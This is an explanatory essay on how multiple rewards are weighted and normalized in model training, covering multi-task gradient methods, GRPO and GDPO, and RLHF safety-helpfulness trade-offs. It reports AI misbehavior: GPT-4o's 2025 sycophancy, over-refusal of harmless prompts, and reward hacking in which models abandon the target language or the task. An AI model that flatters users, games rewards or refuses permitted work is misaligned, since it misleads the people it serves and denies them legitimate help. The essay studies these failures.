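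With French and Romanian, fixed weights were clearly better than the special methods, which stayed close to equal weights and did worse on new text. Romanian had about 610,000 training examples and French about 41 million, and a weighting of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best results on both languages.

Xin and colleagues also found that computing a gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. At about that slower speed, they could instead train a network four times as deep with a plain weighted sum of the losses, and it did better on both languages.

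Weighted sums can miss trade-offs in the middle of a concave Pareto front, as they did in the submarine treasure example, and a neural network's front is not guaranteed to be convex. In these experiments, though, no special method found a trade-off that the fixed weights could not reach.

### Why the published numbers disagree

CelebA shows how much the results depend on tuning. These are average errors in percent:

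| Method | Sener and Koltun | Yu and colleagues | Kurin and colleagues | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses | 9.62 | not reported | 9.1 | 9.23 |
| MGDA | 8.25 | 8.95 | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| PCGrad | not reported | 8.69 | 9.07 | 9.35 |

MGDA clearly beats summing the losses in published results but does slightly worse in Xin and colleagues' tests. They suspect that the published baselines were poorly tuned. They also note that many published figures resemble their own results on validation images. Researchers use those images to pick the best version of a network, so results on them look better than they should. Repeating a run with new random seeds doesn't reveal poor tuning. When Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates, the choice of rates changed the result six to seven times as much as the seed did.

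The two critical studies differ on whether the size of the losses matters. On Cityscapes with two tasks, labels and depth, the label loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights still did as well as the special methods. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the label loss a weight below 0.2, so balancing did matter. The results may differ partly because Kurin and colleagues could pick a different stage of training for each measure, so a run that was good at labels early and at depth late would look good at both.

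Xin and colleagues' weight of less than 0.2 for labels cannot be compared with the 0.89 that Kendall and colleagues found on the same photographs, because the two groups used different loss functions and a different number of tasks. A weight's meaning depends on the units of the loss it multiplies.

### What adaptive methods still offer

The rebuttal depends on a search that takes a lot of compute. If the weights are positive, add up to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, two tasks have nine possible weightings and three tasks have 36. Forty tasks would need much finer steps and have far too many weightings to try. Xin and colleagues call their own approach computationally prohibitive and recommend work on searches that need less compute. GradNorm needs only a few runs to tune α, and its average weights can then serve as fixed ones. Kurin and colleagues' plain sum needs no search over weights, but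 they don't rule out settings where it does badly.

In reinforcement learning, which Xin and colleagues left open, Kurin and colleagues tested the plain sum of losses on Meta-World, but they normalized the rewards first, which removed much of the difference in scale. They stored the original rewards and normalized them only when the agent learned from them, so that similar events did not end up with different rewards. They believe the shared agent in Yu and colleagues' comparison did so badly because it lacked reward normalization. They also suspect that PCGrad's small lead on 50 tasks came from evening out the remaining differences in scale, which PopArt could do with less computation.

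Later work in robot control is consistent with the translation result, since the improvement in the multi-task agent of Nauman, Cygan and colleagues came mostly from a larger value network. This is only indirect evidence against gradient surgery, because they did not vary the rule for combining gradients.

### One policy with two drives

These methods behave differently when two rewards compete for the same action. Suppose the bunny at the fork has a policy with one parameter, the probability of going left. The food reward pushes this probability up with a strength of 1, and the wolf reward pushes it down with a strength of 0.5. With a plain sum, the bunny again learns to go left, but if the wolf rewards are ten times as large, it learns to go right.

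With only one parameter, the two gradients point in opposite directions. PCGrad removes both entirely, and MGDA finds a combination of length zero. GradNorm with α = 0 makes them equally long, so they cancel. The factor of 10 no longer matters under any of these methods, but the bunny learns nothing, so its probability of going left stays where it started.

Yu and colleagues point out that two tasks' gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed in a real policy, which has many parameters and noisy gradients. They accept that learning could in theory slow down near points of exact opposition, but they did not see this in their experiments. However, their robot arm performed one task at a time, so no single movement had to satisfy two rewards.

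## Normalizing correctness and format rewards in language-model training

Like the bunny's two drives, the rewards for a language model's answer all shape a single policy, so improving one can worsen another. A developer might reward a model for solving a maths problem correctly, following a required layout and staying under a length limit, but training it to write shorter answers can also make them wrong more often.

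### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer earns a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Comparing the answers with one another removes the need for a separate value network to predict the expected reward.

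Suppose one answer out of four is correct, and a correct answer earns 1 while an incorrect one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5. The advantages would be the same if a correct answer earned 100.

### The reward with the larger spread

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and compute the z-score of the total. This divides every reward by the same standard deviation, so it cannot correct an imbalance between them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, in large groups with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1. The correlations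 are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward has five times as much influence as the first.

Two rewards can differ in spread even if both are either 0 or 1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses the formula √(p(1 − p)) for the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward, where p is the share of answers that pass. If half of the answers are correct and 98 percent have the right format, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so correctness has about 3.6 times as much influence as format. The format reward loses influence as the model masters the format, even though its weight stays the same.

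Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the training run they plot, the readability scores varied more. A three-billion-parameter Llama model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and answered in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99 in one example. On test sentences, GRPO raised this model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's 36 percent of the time. When the researchers instead computed a z-score for each reward and then added the z-scores, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69 percent of the time.

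### Normalizing each reward first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, proposed the same change with an extra step at the end. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, works as follows:

1. Compute each answer's z-score within its group, separately for each reward.
2. Multiply the z-scores by the rewards' weights and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch, which contains the answers to many questions, and divide by their standard deviation plus a small constant ε.

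The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards. Without it, training sometimes failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned that GRPO gives different outcomes the same advantages. Suppose there are two answers and two pass/fail rewards, so that each answer has a total of 0, 1 or 2. The table leaves out the batch-level step:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | Separate normalization |
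|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

When GRPO compares two answers, one that beats the other on both rewards gets no more credit than one that beats it on only one. Normalizing each reward separately gives the answer that wins on both a credit of 0.71 for each reward.

Liu and colleagues also give an example with three answers, each with a total reward of 1. Two pass only the first test and one passes only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would not, but with equal weights it also gives 0, because each answer passes exactly one test, so its z-scores on the two rewards are opposite and sum to 0.

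The two methods do differ if one answer passes only the first test, two pass only the second, and a fourth passes neither. GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer that passed the first test and 0.37 to each of the two that passed the second, so it gives more credit for the rarer success.

### Tool calling, mathematics and code

The first experiment trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and depended on whether the model had named the right tool and filled in the right parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1. The models wrote four answers to each question and trained for 100 steps. These are averages over five runs on a public benchmark of tool calls:

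| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0 percent may come from the difference in scale. If half of the answers earn the maximum on each reward and half earn the minimum, the correctness reward has six times the spread of the format reward. GRPO still magnifies a format difference in any group whose answers are equally correct, but without the division that difference stays small. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

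In the mathematics experiment, three models trained on 40,000 competition problems, generating sixteen answers to each. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned a separate reward of 1. On all five test sets, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO. GDPO was also more accurate on every test set for the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but for the two larger models, each method was more accurate on some test sets.

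The hardest test set, from the AIME competition, shows what the length reward cost:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | Answers over the limit: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models solved more AIME problems before training than after it.

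For code, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model earned rewards for the share of tests its program passed and for a short, fully correct answer. GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO on four test sets. When the researchers added a reward for programs that ran without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's rate of answers over the length limit was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of faulty programs was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool calling, so some of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

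### Difficulty as a hidden weight

In the mathematics runs, the length reward reached nearly its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while the correctness reward fell. To make the 7-billion-parameter model put correctness first, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. They then repeated the test with a conditional length reward, which pays 1 only if the answer is both short enough and correct. The table shows the share of AIME answers over the limit:

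| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, reducing the weight to half had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights do not reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than the other. The weighted sum explains part of this. With equal weights, GRPO lowered the model's accuracy on AIME by 5.2 points and raised its compliance with the length limit by 83.5 points. If the training problems behaved similarly, this change would increase the total reward at any length weight above 5.2/83.5 ≈ 0.06. The four weights tested are all well above 0.06, so they all favor short answers, much as most weights sent the submarine to the same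 treasure.

With equal weights, the ordinary reward gives a short wrong answer 1, the same as a long correct one, while the conditional reward gives the short wrong answer 0. Under the conditional reward, the model therefore gets no reward for writing less on problems it never solves, which may be why violations rose most on AIME.

With equal weights and the conditional reward, the GDPO model solved 57.7 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 53.1 percent under the ordinary length reward and 55.4 percent before training. The GRPO model solved 53.3 percent. Liu and colleagues write that the weights now have more predictable effects. This is true of GRPO, whose violations rose steadily as the weight fell. But for GDPO on AIME, nearly all of the rise came from the first cut, from 1 to 0.75, and the next two cuts added less than a point.

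### When a reward hardly varies

Normalizing each reward separately removes differences in scale between the rewards, including differences that matter. Suppose a checker grades the format of four answers, giving 0.99 to the first, which has a stray space, and 1.00 to the rest. The z-scores are −1.5 for the first answer and 0.5 for each of the others. They would be the same if the first answer had ignored the format completely and scored 0. Moral theories lose information about stakes in the same way when an agent normalizes them one decision at a time.

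The format penalty can cancel out a much more important reward. If the answer with the stray space is also the only correct one, its z-scores are 1.5 for correctness and −1.5 for format, while the other three answers each get −0.5 and 0.5. With equal weights, all four sums are zero, so the model learns nothing from having solved the problem. GRPO would add the raw rewards before normalizing, which gives totals of 1.99, 1, 1 and 1 and an advantage of 1.5 for the correct answer.

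The batch-level step cannot fix this, because it divides the sums for all answers by the same number after the format and correctness scores have been combined. It can even magnify small differences. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, a 2026 paper on reweighting rewards as the model masters them, shows that when a single reward varies in only M of the batch's B groups, the batch-level step multiplies the advantages in those groups by √(B/M). This factor is 2 if the reward varies in a quarter of the batch's groups. A difference as small as a stray space then counts twice as much because most other questions produced no differences.

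The constant ε has little effect unless the spread is about as small as ε. The format scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.005, so the ε of 0.0001 used in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) would shrink their z-scores by only 2 percent, and the 0.000001 used in *MemCalib* (2026) would shrink them by 0.02 percent. An ε of 0.5 would keep the stray space unimportant, but it would also halve the z-scores of a pass/fail reward split evenly between passes and failures. DreamerV3 makes a similar compromise by never dividing by less than 1.

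Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) write in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that ε stabilizes a format reward that is nearly constant within a group. ε prevents division by zero when the reward is exactly constant, but it has almost no effect when the rewards are 0.99 and 1.00.

Olaleye and colleagues describe the effect as a weight that changes from question to question. GDPO in effect multiplies each reward's weight by one over its standard deviation among the answers to that question, up to a limit of 1/ε. They note that this matters mainly for continuous rewards. With four answers, a pass/fail reward that varies at all has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58. The format, length and error rewards in Liu and colleagues' experiments were all pass/fail, so the problem largely did not affect them.

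Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage a magnified small reward can do under ordinary GRPO. Language-model agents carried out household tasks in a text simulation. They earned 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus at most 0.1 per attempt for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Early in training, all the attempts in a group often fail, so their scores differ only in small rewards and penalties. The z-score then scales these differences up to about the size that a difference between success and failure would have.

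Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward. In all three runs, the largest advantages were about the same size and success ended at 1 percent or less. The agents had learned to make their surroundings perfectly predictable instead of doing the task. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents without the prediction reward. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but it tests the cause directly. Adding the rewards before normalizing protected the agents only in groups where some attempts succeeded. Normalizing the rewards separately would magnify a small reward even in those groups.

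RAGEN-2, a 2026 study of reasoning collapse in language-model agents, shows that dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies the random error in the estimated gradient. As a result, questions on which rewards barely differ produce the noisiest updates.

A developer can avoid much of this by filtering the groups. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains models that write several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and one for speed. It normalizes the two rewards separately, but keeps a question only if at least one answer is correct and the fastest and slowest answers differ by more than a set threshold. Without the filter, training eventually collapsed. The developer still has to choose the threshold by deciding how large a difference in speed matters.

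### Replications and criticisms in 2026

Separate normalization spread quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as an option in TRL, a widely used training library, and calls it essential when rewards have very different scales or variances. Chen and colleagues' model, which answers questions about images, was about 2 percent more accurate on average with GDPO than with GRPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, applied the method to three continuous rewards, for accuracy, completeness and language quality, and also found that it beat GRPO. The model gets the language reward only if its caption's length is within a set range of a reference caption's, since a model can raise its accuracy score by writing too little and its completeness score by writing too much.

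A comparison on code was less favorable to GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on seven rewards and tested them on 228 programming problems. GDPO's model solved one more problem than GRPO's at three sizes and three fewer at the fourth. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher for the largest.

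Their own method did better than both, and its average for the largest model was 4.2 points above GRPO's. It changes only the number that divides the summed rewards, which it computes from the correlations between the rewards. Every answer in a group has the same divisor, so the improvement must come from how strongly each question counts in training. The developer's weights and the rewards' raw spreads still determine the balance between rewards within the group.

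Equal scales do not guarantee stable training either. *Two is better than one* trains a model without giving it correct answers, rewarding it for agreement among its answers and for its own confidence. Even though the two rewards were normalized separately and weighted equally, the model began to degenerate around step 240. Adding a penalty on the small share of tokens that drive the loss of variety kept training stable for longer.

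Correlations between rewards also change their influence. Two rewards that rise and fall together push the model in the same direction twice, as the copied wolf modules do under the sum rule. Olaleye and colleagues' method removes the correlations before applying the weights. On a tool-calling task with three rewards, it reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven paired runs, but its accuracy on new examples was slightly lower.

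The correction can also turn a reward into a penalty. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, and a correlation of 0.98 between them, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so the model learns to break the format. In a mathematics run with such rewards, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues show that, with these starting weights, the format weight becomes negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55.

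Adding more rewards weakens the effect of each. Ichihara and colleagues prove that with K uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, so the correlation for correctness drops to 0.45 if it is one of five rewards. The logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) include a run with five separately normalized rewards that failed, apparently for this reason. Three variants also failed to beat the baseline, though one ran out of memory, so its failure is weak evidence about the method. The book recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, as Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward does.

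*RVPO* (2026) objects that an average of z-scores still lets a gain on one reward offset a loss on another. For example, an answer with z-scores of 1.5 and −0.5 gets the same average as one with 0.5 on both. If the second reward represents a rule the model must never break, putting both rewards on the same scale doesn't stop the model from breaking it.

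## Weighing helpfulness, safety and user approval in chat models

A program can check whether a maths answer is right and measure its length, but it can't directly measure whether a chat model's answer is helpful or harmless. Developers usually train for these qualities with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They often combine several scores, and how they combine them determines how much helpfulness the model gives up for safety or for users' approval.

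### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, its chatbot with 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers to quirks in the people who judge them instead of improving the answers. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model gets before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

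OpenAI wrote that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and it wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the final behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

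Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan, and a candid answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.6 lower on the approval signal. The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once the weight on approval exceeds 0.2/0.6, or one third, of the weight on the primary signal.

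Changes that pass their tests separately can also do harm together. OpenAI tests many adjustments one at a time and then combines them into a single model. In the example, an approval weight of 0.25 cuts candor's lead from 0.2 to 0.05. If another change favors flattery by 0.1, candor still scores higher with either change alone, but flattery scores 0.05 higher with both. The April update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined.

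OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it. Neither post identifies the primary signal, lists the other signals, gives their weights or states whether OpenAI normalized them before combining them. The posts also do not compare the update with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it is unknown how much of the flattery came from that signal. Willison (2025), a blogger who had called the first post "relatively thin", welcomed the second as much more in-depth and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

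### How the update passed its tests

The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts, but none of the tests before launch tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test offered little protection because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update had just turned into a reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on a count of approval, even if the approval reward is weighted too heavily. Arbi-Q's arbitrator had a similar advantage because it trained on the score Simpkins and Isbell used to rank the agents.

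A later study in *Science* suggests that flattery would pass many tests of this kind. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single flattering exchange made people up to 28 percent less willing to apologize or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred the flattering models. If users generally behave this way, a reward for approval directly encourages flattery, and collecting more clicks would not correct this.

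OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a release, and weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. The last would change the exchange rate itself, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a different habit, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, to a single reward. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures even more. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under this personality as elsewhere.

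OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it shows that one specific reward favored the habit. But OpenAI didn't publish this reward's weight either, so the case doesn't show how large a reward has to be before a habit takes hold.

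OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It picked up the same habit, though it never had a Nerdy personality.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Some developers have published their formulas. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety, because the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. *Llama 2* (2023) gives this rule for choosing between their scores, which run from 0 to 1:

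- The reward is the safety score if the prompt has a tag marking it as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15.
- Otherwise the reward is the helpfulness score.

On Meta's test data, 89 percent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe answers.

The rule never adds helpfulness to safety, so it has no explicit exchange rate between them. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness counts only to the extent that it affects the safety model's score. That model's choices matched those of human raters in 64.5 percent of safety comparisons and 56.2 percent of helpfulness comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

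On other prompts, a tiny change in the safety score can change the reward a lot. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. The rule can even favor the less safe of two answers. An answer with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05, less than the 0.14 for an answer just below the threshold. The trade-off between helpfulness and safety therefore depends on the threshold, the tags and the share of training prompts that carry them.

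Meta then converted the chosen score back to an unbounded scale and whitened it, which normally means computing its z-score. Whitening made training more stable and balanced the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is the KL divergence multiplied by 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Without a fixed spread in the rewards, the strength of this penalty relative to the reward would vary between reward models. GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately.

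Human raters found that the Llama 2 models broke safety rules about as often as the other chat models tested, or less often, on about 2,000 hostile prompts. Meta varied the amount of safety training data from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside about 900,000 helpfulness examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

The models refused more legitimate requests as the safety data grew. They wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Meta's own reward models supplied the scores. The experiment changed the data but kept the switch, so it does not show what the switch contributed.

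### Safe RLHF's learned multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (2023) also uses two models, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, but it sets a limit on harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarizes the method, the chat model should earn the highest average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold d. Training maximizes

R − λ(C − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes along, much like the multiplier that limited the submarine's dive times. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also handle images, gives the update for λ, where J is a running average of the cost, measured from the limit, and α is a step size:

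ln λ′ = ln λ + α·λ·J

λ grows while the model is too harmful and shrinks once the average cost is below the limit. With α = 0.1 and J = 0.5, a λ of 1 rises to 1.05, and a λ of 4 rises to 4.89.

The formula in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harm a weight of λ/(1 + λ). These weights always add up to 1, so a large multiplier shifts the balance without making the updates much larger. At λ = 4, for example, they are 0.2 and 0.8. *Safe RLHF* splits the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, so the penalty's weight doesn't depend on λ. The penalty also makes the best mix of answers change gradually with λ. A chat model can therefore settle on a compromise, whereas the submarine had to alternate between two extremes.

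If someone multiplies the helpfulness scores by ten, λ has to be ten times as large to keep the same balance, and the update raises it until the model meets the limit again. The scale of the helpfulness reward therefore affects only this period of adjustment and the relative weight of the KL penalty. The designer sets the balance through the limit and the cost model's numbers.

A limit on the average cost still lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 9, the average is 0, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the distribution of costs. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the chat model is writing, without changing the model's parameters.

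### Rule-Based Rewards and fitted weights

OpenAI's researchers fitted the weights to a ranking instead. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a score computed from written rules to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a probability estimated with the help of a language model grader. Most are probabilities that a statement about the answer is true, for instance that the answer contains a short apology or criticizes the user. The number of φs ranges from 18 to 23, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy.

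The researchers generate four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the rules rank those answers. The weights w then change to reduce a loss for every pair in which one answer should beat another:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3.5 to a working piece of malware and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The loss starts at 1 + 3.5 − 0.5 = 4 and falls to zero once the rules score the refusal at least 4 points above the malware. If the helpfulness scores were ten times as large, the gap would have to be at least 31 points. Fitting adjusts the rule weights to the reward model's scale, so a new reward model needs a new fit, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. The designers set the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety mainly through the rankings, which they write in words.

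Mu and colleagues compared the result with a model trained only on helpfulness and one whose reward model also learned from people's safety ratings. Research team members judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
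| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score treats a point of unsafe answers as about as bad as a point of needless refusals. Rule-based rewards do best if a point of unsafe answers is between about 0.3 and 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals. Above 4.5, the model trained on human safety ratings is better, despite having the lowest F1 score. The rule-based model's F1 lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only model could be due to chance, since the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

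An appendix contains a direct test of reward scale. The researchers set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for one with disallowed content, and then multiplied them all by 10. These are automated results for smaller models. (The appendix appears to have two column headings the wrong way round, since they contradict the paper's text, and the table corrects them.)

| Rule weights | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
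|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

The tenfold weights made the model somewhat safer and more likely to refuse, although the change in refusals could be due to chance. They had a far larger effect on the style of the refusals.

The balance also depends on the mix of training data. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused every safe request in their test set. Only a third of the rated sets for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety ratings made up 1 percent of the reward model's data. In another test, the researchers dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and used the rules alone, similar to Llama 2's switch, and needless refusals increased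 slightly.

### What a weight becomes inside one network

Humphrys could find the strength of each drive in a table of eight rewards. A chat model has no separate modules for approval and safety, and once training ends only the network's parameters remain. During training, each sampled answer changes those parameters by roughly

learning rate × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) × (the direction that makes the answer more likely)

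where A₁ is the answer's advantage on the first reward and w₁ is that reward's weight.

One view is that training approximately maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards. Averaged over many answers, the changes to the model point in the direction that raises this sum fastest. If training runs long enough and samples enough different answers, the weights act as exchange rates between the rewards, as in the business plan example.

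Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent need not want reward at all. He and Quintin Pope developed the idea into shard theory the same year. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. For example, a child who gets juice after reaching for it becomes more likely to reach for juice when they see it, without acquiring a general goal of being rewarded.

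On this view, reward size affects how strongly each context-bound value forms. A chat model rewarded for user approval might develop a strong habit of praising business plans, but it would not necessarily seek approval in situations unlike its training.

A model with only two possible answers shows how far the two views agree. Let p be the probability of the flattering answer and g its lead in total reward. On average, each step raises the log-odds of flattery by

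learning rate × g × p(1 − p)

Suppose p starts at 50 percent and the learning rate times the number of steps is 10. With a lead of 0.1, p rises to about 56 percent, and with a lead of 1 it rises to about 87 percent. Unlimited training would take both close to 100 percent, as the first view predicts. In a run that stops earlier, the size of the reward determines how strong the habit becomes, as shard theory predicts. If p starts at 0.1 percent instead, the model almost never tries the behavior, so the first step is about 250 times smaller and p hardly moves even with a lead of 1.

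### Evidence for the two views

The tenfold rule weights moved the trade-off in the direction that a weighted sum predicts, which supports the first view for prompts similar to those in training. But training also changes traits that no reward measures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy policy trained with GRPO on rewards that depended on a hidden quality of each action. A trait correlated with this quality became more common, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. The changes closely matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that predicts how a trait spreads from its covariance with reproductive success.

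Something similar may have happened to the helpfulness-only model of Mu and colleagues. Its training data contained nothing about safety, yet reinforcement learning raised the share of answers without disallowed content from 71.1 to 84.9 percent in the smaller model. Mu and colleagues suggest that the data rewarded politeness, which may go along with safety. Both views allow for such side effects, so this evidence cannot settle which is right.

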